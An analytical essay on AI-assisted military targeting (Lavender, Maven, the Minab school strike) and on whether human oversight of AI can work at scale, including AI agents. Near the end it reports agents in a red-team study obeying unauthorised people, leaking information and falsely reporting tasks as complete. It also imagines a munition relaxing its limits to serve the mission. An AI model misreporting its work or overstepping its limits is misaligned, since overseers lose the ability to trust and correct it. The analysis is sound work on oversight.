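|---|---|---|
| Data | Analysts study satellite images, intercepted messages and informants' reports | Combines the sources and recognises objects in images |
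| Nomination | Analysts propose a building, vehicle or person as a target | Suggests targets and ranks them |
| Verification | Analysts check that the target is what the file says and that the file is current | Compares new images with old ones |
| Legal and collateral-damage assessment | Lawyers check that the attack is lawful; specialists estimate the harm to civilians | Estimates how many people are nearby and models the blast |
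| Approval | A commander accepts or refuses the target | Presents the options on a screen |
| Strike | A crew attacks, or aborts if something looks wrong | Matches the target with an aircraft and a munition |
| Damage assessment | Analysts establish what the strike hit | Reads damage reports and proposes new targets |

Each stage relies on the ones before it. If the file describes a building as a barracks, the lawyer asks whether attacking a barracks is lawful, and the damage specialist assumes that soldiers live there. Their approvals then add little evidence that the file is right. Similarly, a second Patriot battery's report adds little if the same interference misled both batteries.

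*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that software has supported targeting decisions since the 1970s. Early systems followed hand-written decision trees, while many newer ones learn from data. The paper argues that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another, and the two wars support this. In Gaza, the software reportedly predicted whether a person was a militant. In Iran, it drew on a database of known sites, and at least one record was years out of date.

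### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation into how the Israeli army chose people to bomb early in the Gaza war. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) is based on anonymous accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war.

The officers said that a system called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. According to Fortune (2024), the data behind it included some civil defence workers, which could have caused it to misclassify rescue workers as fighters. At one point Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

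The main human check was an intelligence officer's review. Early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or finding out why the system had marked someone. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), one officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing and said people often served only as a "rubber stamp".

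In those seconds, officers mostly confirmed that the target was a man. The armed groups' fighters were men, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. But if Lavender had wrongly flagged a male ambulance driver as a fighter, this check could not catch the error.

According to Abraham's sources, the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. Staff had checked several hundred marked people by hand before the army approved general use of the lists, about two weeks into the war. If the same rate applied to all 37,000 marked people, about 3,700 of them had only a loose connection to an armed group or none.

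Somebody also had to decide how high a score made a person a target. A lower cut-off makes more people targets and usually means more of them are misidentified. That single decision affected thousands of people, so it needed much more scrutiny than an officer could give any one name. The army has not published the cut-off or said who chose it.

Other steps in the process made mistakes deadlier. The Conversation describes a related system, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the army when a marked person returned home, often to their family. According to Nordot, the officers also said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-ranking Hamas member, and as many as 100 for a commander. Under those limits, the army could approve a strike even when an assessment of civilian harm correctly predicted that it would kill a whole household.

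The Israeli military disputes this account. It told the Guardian, which had published the same officers' testimony, that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition. Nover points out in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender existed.

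Both accounts could be partly true, because an order to examine each target independently does not prove that officers followed it. Records of how long they spent on each file and how many targets they rejected would be better evidence, but the military has not released any.

Later reporting supports parts of the investigation. In December 2024, the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilians. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it still followed the law. The same month, the Washington Post reported that the army had begun requiring only one piece of human intelligence, instead of two, to confirm a Lavender prediction.

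These reports make it more credible that the army loosened its checks, but they do not confirm the 20-second reviews or the 10% error rate. Those claims still rest on a few unnamed officers, and the Guardian's article is not independent confirmation because it used the same sources. Nobody has established how many people died because Lavender wrongly marked them, or how long the reported practice lasted.

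### Maven and the war on Iran

The American system used in Iran, the Maven Smart System, is used at more stages of the targeting process than Lavender reportedly was. It grew out of a Pentagon project started in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, later developed it into a system that combines radar signals, satellite images, communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield.

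Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, explains that commanders can have Maven list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. Maven can then suggest which unit should attack and with which munition. After a strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Maven had also included Anthropic's Claude, which scans and summarises documents, since late 2024.

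The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven. According to the White House, US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets after 38 days.

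A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate does not show how long each target was reviewed, because the United States had compiled its list over decades and many people can review targets at the same time. The number of reviewers and the time each spent on a target are not public, so outsiders cannot judge how careful the review was.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to check that they were attacking legitimate military targets, and that mistakes would follow.

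### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a British group that documents civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or under. A local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. Many parents said the strike came within half an hour of the first notice that the school was closing.

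A UN fact-finding mission found that a US airstrike hit the school in Minab with two cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission counted 157 dead and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object.

The school building once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), but satellite images show that the site later changed. The New York Times (2026) found that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), identified separate entrances built by early 2016 and a play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

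The US government has not published its findings. Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, while Trump said he did not think a conclusive report was possible. Lawmakers say the officer leading the investigation submitted an initial version of the report in April. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), about two dozen senators demanded the complete report by 20 July, but the Pentagon had not released it by 26 November.

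Explanations of the error therefore come mainly from unnamed officials. In July, Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about possible targets was severely out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

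According to EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, sources said that Maven had recommended the school site for attack, that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, and that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site. A US official told NPR that Central Command had only one staff member assigned to reducing civilian casualties, after defence secretary Pete Hegseth had scaled back that work (Bowman and Brumfiel, 2026).

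The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, also reports that targeting staff missed an analyst's note about changes at the site because their computer systems were not connected. These reports and Albergotti's description of normal practice suggest how each check could have worked and where it may have failed.

| Check | What it could have caught | What reports say happened |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the target database | The fence, new entrances and play area | The record still described an IRGC facility |
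| Automatic warnings | A record that nobody had verified for years | Senior commanders bypassed them |
| Human review 24 to 48 hours before a strike | Differences between old and current images | It is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison |
| Legal review | A school on the target list | Lawyers would have removed a known school, but the record did not identify one |
| Civilian-harm assessment | Children inside the building | Specialists did not assess the site |
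| Commander's approval | A file without recent verification | The approving officer's name and the time spent on the decision are not public |
| Damage assessment | The mistake, in time to help prevent others | Analysts finished two stages within a week, but nobody had ordered the third by early July |

A US official told CNN that the Pentagon meant its investigation to replace the third stage of the damage assessment, but one of CNN's sources said both could have gone ahead at the same time. Central Command also restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, so commanders still ordering strikes could not learn from them.

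### How far the software was to blame

Albergotti argues that people caused the disaster, because analysts failed to notice the changes in satellite images or to add public information about the school to the database. Officials likewise told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Both accounts are compatible with Bloomberg's later one, since people may have left a wrong record in the database, Maven may have turned it into a recommendation, and other people may have trusted the recommendation without checking the record.

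It is harder to determine whether US forces would have struck the school without Maven. The compound had probably been on a target list for years, so planners working by hand might have chosen it too. But Bloomberg reported that Maven cut the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Someone might have noticed the school in that time, or planners might have spent it copying coordinates between systems. The unpublished investigation may contain the answer.

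Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). If Maven accurately passed on the official database's contents, it may have worked as designed. But building records predictably go out of date, so a good design would require someone to verify an old record before the system could base a recommendation on it.

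Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. His uncertainty is plausible because, as Judge Lin found, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts. Anthropic therefore could not check whether Claude had summarised the evidence about the site correctly.

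Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not independently select or remove targets and that commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. This explains who had formal authority, but it does not show that the commander who approved the Minab target had enough time and current information to refuse it.

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command also strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases by itself.

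If CNN's sources are right, better warnings alone would not have saved the school, because commanders bypassed the warnings they already had. A software block would be harder to ignore. For example, the software could withhold any target that nobody had verified in the past 90 days until a named analyst had examined a current image. A commander might still need to bypass the block in an emergency, but would have to record a reason.

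The legal consequences depend partly on those warnings. Human Rights Watch argues that the United States broke the law even if nobody meant to attack a school, because it did not take all feasible precautions. The public evidence supports this argument, since an internet search could have revealed the school. Proving an individual's guilt is harder if the person sincerely believed the building was military, but that defence would be weaker if they had deliberately bypassed a warning about old intelligence.

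### Whether decision support helps armies obey the law

The rule on precautions requires armies to do what is feasible to verify a target, and software can make much more verification feasible. Analysts would struggle to compare old and new images of 13,000 sites by hand before a war, but software could find the sites that had changed and send them to analysts. Targeting experts cited by The Decoder also suggest automatic comparisons with services such as Google Maps. An army with such tools could hardly claim that it had no feasible way to identify a school already marked on the map.

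People also make fatal targeting mistakes without AI. The crew of the USS Vincennes killed 290 people when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder signal, but the crew, under stress, believed it was a descending F-14 fighter. A display that made them compare the record with what they believed might have prevented the mistake. Supporters of decision-support systems can therefore reasonably ask critics to compare them with ordinary human targeting.

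The best reported benefit so far is to the safety of American aircrews. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who said that AI had cut the time it takes to send threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Warnings about civilians could reach a crew just as quickly, but they would help only if somebody is looking for civilians and the crew can still abort.

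Evidence that these tools protect civilians is much weaker. According to a separate incident record by Airwars (2026), Cooper denied that US munitions were involved in 38 other reported cases of damage to Iranian schools and health facilities. Even if he is right, showing that Maven helped would require comparing the rates of mistaken strikes on similar targets with and without the software, and no such comparison is public.

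Older accuracy figures for Maven give some reason for caution. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The system has changed since then, and recognising a tank in an image is a different task from keeping a list of buildings up to date. The data are therefore weak evidence about Minab, but they show why an army needs to test each function separately.

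Greater accuracy can coincide with more civilian deaths if an air force attacks more targets. Suppose it strikes 100 targets a day and 4% are mistakes. New software cuts the error rate to 2% but lets the force strike 300 targets a day, so mistaken strikes rise from four to six a day. If the force still struck 100 targets a day, mistaken strikes would fall to two.

So far, the war on Iran does not support the argument that faster strikes may save lives by ending a war sooner. Cooper reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House in July that US forces had mostly exhausted their target list, but fighting was continuing in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and number of strikes with military success.

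Armies' priorities affect which of these outcomes they get. Feldstein says they use targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request features to protect civilians and so do not get them. In his experience, civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing procedures can repeat such errors faster.

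An army could test whether its software helps people challenge those assumptions. Testers could take old records of military sites that have since become schools or clinics, mix them into a realistic target list and give the list to two groups of analysts working at a wartime pace, one with the software and one without. They should count how many civilian sites each group removes and how many valid targets each group wrongly rejects. The test should also include commanders, since in Minab the software's warnings reportedly reached people who chose to go ahead.

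## Whether human control can work at scale

Suppose an army strikes 1,000 targets a day, roughly the pace of the first day of the war on Iran, and wants three people to spend 30 minutes each on every target. The review would take 1,500 person-hours a day, or about 188 eight-hour shifts. One officer spending 20 seconds on each target would finish all 1,000 in under six hours.

Person-hours = cases × reviewers per case × minutes per reviewer ÷ 60

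The table shows what the army can do with 30 reviewers who each work one eight-hour shift, compared with the two extremes.

| Arrangement | Targets a day | Time on each target | Shifts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of every target | 1,000 | Three people, 30 minutes each | 188 |
| One quick look | 1,000 | One person, 20 seconds | 1 |
| 30 reviewers, full review | 160 | Three people, 30 minutes each | 30 |
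| 30 reviewers, full volume | 1,000 | Three people, just under 5 minutes each | 30 |

A commander who sets the number of targets and the number of reviewers also sets how long each review can take. Review time is the easiest of the three to cut unnoticed, because it doesn't appear in the strike count or the staff list.

Preparation can help with fixed targets, but not with a lorry that somebody spotted ten minutes ago. The 30 reviewers could examine 1,000 buildings in a little over six days before a war. On the day of the strike, one person could then spend five minutes comparing each building with a new image. That second check would take about 83 hours of work for all 1,000 buildings, or ten or eleven shifts.

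Extra staff can review more decisions, but they don't shorten the time each one takes. A 30-minute review still takes 30 minutes, and an incoming missile may leave only seconds to respond.

### The case that people cannot keep up

Some sceptics think that oversight would often fail even with enough staff. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can avoid this restriction by adding a nominal reviewer. Fourteen stress that staff have discretion to overrule the algorithm. Seven require "meaningful" human input, but none of them defines it precisely.

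Green argues that all three approaches rely on abilities that people mostly lack. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Letting people overrule a machine therefore doesn't ensure that they do so in the right cases.

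Green acknowledges contrary evidence from an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The staff could consider the report about the family as well as the algorithm's score. This fits the finding that people add most where they are better at the task than the machine, but governments often buy algorithms for tasks that the machine does better.

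Green also argues that oversight rules make faulty systems look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same sentence without the program. Green sees a contradiction in this reasoning, because the tool is useless unless it changes some sentences, and it needs to be good enough to justify those changes. The court could reply that a score may properly change the outcome of a close case, but it would then have to show that the score was reliable enough for that.

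Human oversight can also shift blame from the people who chose a system to the people who use it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the officers. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors mainly responsible because they chose to use such a system. His examples show that this happens but not how common it is, because he doesn't measure how often agencies would have rejected an algorithm if they couldn't point to a human reviewer.

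War adds pressures that a welfare office does not face. In 2026, the drone software company Auterion demonstrated an attack by five small drones on a working Cold War tank at a farm in Maryland. According to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg report, an operator picked five points on an image of the tank, lifted a safety cover and pressed one button. The drones, which carried chalk instead of explosives, then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank one after another. They would have followed the tank if it had moved.

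Here one person still chose the target, so five drones required only one judgement. Control becomes difficult when each drone finds a different target. If 20 munitions over a valley each detect a different vehicle at the same moment, and an officer needs eight seconds to judge each target, she needs 160 seconds to judge them all. If the munitions strike after a 12-second dive unless she objects, she has time to judge only one.

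Manufacturers are working towards fewer operators per drone. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reports flight tests of a system intended to let drones work together under one operator. The Israeli company Aeronautics says it has demonstrated one person controlling several aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*. Demonstrating that one person can direct several aircraft does not show that the same person can judge several targets.

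Competition could erode human control even if every army wanted to keep it. An army with 30 reviewers that insists on full review strikes 160 targets a day, while an enemy that accepts quick approvals strikes 1,000. Fink and Westlake (2026) argue in *NATO Drones: Swarm or Be Swarmed* that Ukraine already uses drone swarms and that NATO has to follow quickly.

This argument is strong for defence against fast attacks, where the enemy sets the pace. It is weaker for attacks on fixed sites such as headquarters, because the attacking army usually decides when to strike. The number of strikes is also a poor measure of advantage. If a tenth of the 1,000 targets are wrong, the faster side wastes 100 strikes a day. An enemy who learns how the software chooses targets can use decoys to increase that number.

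### Command instead of control

If nobody can judge each action in time, people can still judge the conditions under which a machine may act. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a possible example, a test in which a Swedish drone selected and bombed a target by itself but relied on a map that people had drawn. The strike shows that the drone could find a target. To show that the limits worked, testers would also have to place objects that resemble targets outside the permitted area and check whether the drone attacked them.

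In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing meaningful human control with a standard based on how armies already delegate. Under "mission command", which dates back to the Prussian army, a commander sets out a mission's purpose, desired result and acceptable risks, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Meaningful human command would treat a machine as such a subordinate, free to act within the commander's intent and within limits that the army has tested and certified.

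They argue that requiring a person to watch and intervene slows decisions down and depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam. They also argue that it fits badly with the way armies assign responsibility, which follows the chain of command and doesn't depend on who was watching a screen.

This disagreement is partly about what "meaningful human control" means. Hepworth and colleagues define it as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a broader account with two standards, and a commander who understands a weapon, sets tight limits and accepts responsibility might satisfy both.

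The proposal's fictional example shows a more serious difference. A soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. The commander sends the soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle by a partly concealed route and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey. Dust slows the vehicle, which adds 2–3%, so it carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it has no connection and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is partway through it.

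Hepworth and colleagues present this as good judgement within the commander's intent, and for an evacuation it probably is. Waiting could have killed the soldier, and the detour added only a little time. But suppose the munition over the valley has lost its link and is running low on fuel. It has found no tanks in its search area but detects one just outside. If it relaxed its limits to serve the commander's purpose, it would attack that tank when she could not stop it. A limit on a weapon protects people only if the software cannot relax it to help the mission succeed.

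The proposal also allows a machine to divide its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines. The commander would then have approved the overall purpose, but no person would have judged how the machine divided it up.

Mission command between people relies on mutual trust. Hepworth and colleagues accept that this does not carry over to machines, but they think a commander's confidence in a tested system may be enough. A 2020 assessment gave mixed ratings to machines' ability to work with a commander's intent, orders and initiative. They raise all three ratings to "yes", but they base this on the fictional evacuation, in which the vehicle's behaviour was scripted. They also warn that soldiers may trust a machine more than they should. For example, if a logistics vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a software quirk, soldiers may start treating it like a loyal dog.

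### Spending human attention where it counts

Another reply to the sceptics is that people need not examine every case equally. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. Reviewing a random sample of 100 takes 150 person-hours and has about an 88% chance of including at least one wrong target. But the sample will contain only two of them on average, so the other 18 will go ahead unless the discovery stops the whole list. The army can use sampling to judge whether a list is sound, but this does little to protect the people at any particular address.

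Software can direct reviewers to the doubtful cases. If it flags 100 targets that include 15 of the 20 errors, full review of those targets could catch all 15 for the same 150 person-hours. The other five errors are in targets the software was confident about. Reviewing a random sample of 50 from the remaining 900 targets would bring the total to 225 person-hours, which 30 reviewers can manage, but the sample has only about a 25% chance of including any of those five.

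A benefits office might reasonably accept five mistakes in 1,000 payments and correct them later. An army cannot undo a mistaken strike, and the law requires it to take feasible precautions in each attack, so finding no errors in a sample of targets does not excuse it from checking the rest. If it limited itself to 160 proposed targets a day, reviewed each one fully, and about 2% were wrong, about three errors a day would reach the reviewers. If they caught 80% of those, fewer than one a day would get through. Slowing down is often the most reliable way to prevent deadly mistakes when the target can wait.

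AI can also check another AI's work. Suppose a checking tool catches 80% of errors and a person catches 60%. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss fewer than two of the 20 wrong targets on average. If the person misses everything the tool misses, that number rises to four. The combination therefore catches the most errors when the tool uses different evidence, such as a recent satellite image instead of the database that produced the target. The traffic-light ratings that helped physicians are some evidence that such checks work.

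The layers of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe can also reduce the operator's workload, for instance by having an expert review borderline cases. But people who look for patterns across many cases act too late to replace the operator's check, except where a mistake is tolerable.

### Proof before use

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency assumes human oversight will fail until it has evidence that oversight works. He does not conclude that algorithms should run without people.

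The agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the system was, including, in Green's view, facial recognition by police. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision requires judgement about the individual case.

| | Decision follows fixed rules | Decision needs individual judgement |
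|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency would test the combination before using it. It would start with members of the public, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then test with the staff who will do the job. It would also have to plan how to monitor the combination once it is in use. Finally, it would publish its case and wait for approval by the public or an elected body. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission before using surveillance technology.

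Green wrote about civilian government, but the table is also useful for weapons because it separates decisions that armies tend to combine. Deciding whether an object approaching a ship at missile speed is a missile is close to applying fixed rules, and a well-tested system may do it better than a sailor. Judging whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive requires considering the particular attack, so under Green's scheme people should make that decision even if the target-recognition software is excellent.

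Public approval is harder to arrange for weapons than for civilian AI. A city can publish the error rates of a hiring program, but an army that published the conditions in which its drones mistake lorries for tanks would help its enemies exploit those errors. A parliamentary committee with access to secret test results could give approval on the public's behalf. Approving every software update may be too slow, since drone software in Ukraine can become outdated within months. The committee could instead approve a type of use and a pass mark, and leave the army to test each new version against them.

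The proposal would produce a test result that others could criticise, which a sentence about "human review" in a policy does not. It would not guarantee good oversight, because an agency can design an easy test.

### Software agents

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents, programs that carry out a task by taking many actions themselves. Suppose a company gives its agents 100 tasks a day and each takes 200 actions, such as opening a file or sending an email. Reviewing all 20,000 actions at 30 seconds each would take one person about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts, and staff might have done the tasks themselves in that time.

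Leaving the actions unchecked is risky even if each is very reliable. If one action in 1,000 is wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that a task of 200 actions contains at least one is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the EU's AI Act is poorly suited to AI agents. Article 14 assumes that overseers can understand what a system is doing while it acts, and can stop it or reverse its output. An automatic stop works only if somebody foresaw the event that should trigger it, which is difficult for an agent designed to handle new situations. Reversal requires a safe earlier state to return to. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it cannot recall a confidential document that its agent has emailed to a competitor.

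Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap between the provider's duties and the deployer's. The provider may meet part of its duty by specifying oversight measures for the deployer, but they argue that the deployer's general duty to follow the instructions does not clearly require it to set up complex measures. Many agents fall outside these rules because they are not high-risk systems. An agent that ran the supermarket's recruitment would be covered, but one that managed a company's files might not be.

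Baum and colleagues propose that people authorise an agent's conduct in advance and inspect it afterwards. The authorisation has four elements, shown here for a recruitment agent.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Find 50 suitable applicants to interview for cashier jobs |
| Authorisation boundaries | The agent may read applications and book interviews, but may not send rejections or contact former employers |
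| Considerations | A career break does not count against an applicant |
| Escalation triggers | The agent stops and calls a recruiter if it shortlists people with career breaks at less than half the rate of others |

The last element deals with harm that builds up across actions that each look reasonable, as when the professor's diary assistant turned away mostly students. If the assistant also forwarded her unpublished manuscript to everyone with a good reason to ask for it, a trigger could count the messages and alert her before the manuscript had circulated too widely.

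Boundaries are more dependable when something outside the agent enforces them. An agent without access to the email system cannot send a rejection, no matter how it interprets its instructions or what an applicant persuades it to do. People can then review the few actions that are hard to undo. If 400 of the 20,000 actions are hard to undo and each review takes three minutes, reviewing them all takes 20 hours, or two and a half eight-hour shifts.

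Baum and colleagues think such a scheme can satisfy Article 14. Readable records of the agent's conduct would let overseers monitor it, and the triggers and outside controls would let them intervene. They accept that a company could reduce the scheme to an empty formality, with a well-written authorisation that nobody compares with what the agent did. They also doubt that current agents meet the conditions. They cite a study in which researchers attacked working agents and catalogued eleven kinds of failure, including obeying people who had no authority over the agent, disclosing sensitive information and reporting tasks as complete when they were not. They conclude that organisations should wait to deploy a high-risk agent if it cannot be overseen effectively. Whether the law also requires them to wait depends on the risk and context of each case.

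Agents that misreport their work are a particular problem for this approach, because inspecting the work afterwards depends on accurate records. The company should therefore take its logs from the email system or the database, not from the agent's account of what it did.

### Where the sides really differ

Green wants people to keep making the decisions that need judgement, and Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to remain responsible. Neither defends having a reviewer approve killing someone in 20 seconds. Much of the remaining disagreement between sceptics and defenders of human control is about facts.

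Human control at scale depends partly on whether reviewers make independent mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss 40% of wrong targets. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only about one wrong target in 20. If the same things mislead all three, they will all miss eight in 20. When reviewers see the same screen, the evidence mostly supports the sceptics. Green cites experiments in which people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight than other considerations, apparently without realising it. A shared score therefore pushes every reviewer in the same direction. With the Patriot batteries and the outdated record of the school in Minab, one fault also passed through several checks. The staff in Allegheny County did better, which suggests that reviewers need separate evidence more than they need additional colleagues. Shared errors can be easier to trace, though. If 20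 wrong targets all come from the same old database, a reviewer who finds one knows where to look for the rest.

Sceptics and defenders also disagree about how much harm people can repair afterwards. Oversight by sample, complaint or later audit makes sense only if people can repair the harm. Green points out that a right to human review after a decision puts the burden on the person already harmed, who may not know about the right or may wait a long time for a remedy. A family that receives its housing benefit six months late may already have lost its home. An organisation should therefore count a decision as reversible only if it can reverse the consequences in time, and should fully check all other decisions, including strikes, before they take effect.

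The case for authorising machines in advance depends heavily on whether the limits on them hold in unfamiliar conditions. Guns that defend ships give some support, but they operate where there are few civilians. Evidence from AI agents is less encouraging. Gardhouse and colleagues recount experiments from 2025 in which Anthropic had a version of Claude run an office vending machine. After improvements that included adding a second agent as "CEO", it did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Today's models are far more capable, so these losses don't show how they would perform. But the experiments show that success in one place may not carry over to another, especially if people there try to exploit the system.

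Some limits are also easier to enforce than others. A rule that a munition must land after 30 minutes needs only a clock. A rule that it must stay inside a valley needs accurate navigation, which an enemy can jam or deceive, and a rule that it may attack only tanks depends on the recognition software that may be at fault. Defenders have a stronger case for limits like the time limit. For the others, they need trials in hostile conditions, and the fictional evacuation is no substitute for such trials.

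Better data will not settle whether a general authorisation counts as a human decision to kill. Those who think it does see no important difference between a commander who sends a munition to destroy any tank in a valley and an artillery officer who orders fire on a trench. The officer may never see the people she kills, but nobody doubts that she decided to kill them.

Mission command is a less helpful comparison than it appears. When a commander orders a lieutenant to stop enemy vehicles on a road, the lieutenant still looks at a particular lorry and decides whether to fire. If a machine replaces the lieutenant, nobody makes that decision. Baum and colleagues' account of software agents would hold the person who authorised the machine answerable for the harm even if she was not at fault. This ensures that somebody owes the victims an explanation, but she may not have decided on the deaths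 she has to explain.

One way to test an authorisation is to ask the commander, before launch, what the weapon might strike and why each of those things would be a lawful target. If she knows of three enemy tanks in an empty valley, she can answer, and the attack is hard to distinguish from the artillery officer's. If she has authorised attacks on any armoured vehicle within 50 kilometres for the next six hours, she can only describe a category and hope the machine applies it as she would. The operator in Maryland picked out the tank and so would pass this test. People who believe a machine should never select whom to kill would reject even the attack in the valley, however accurate the weapon.
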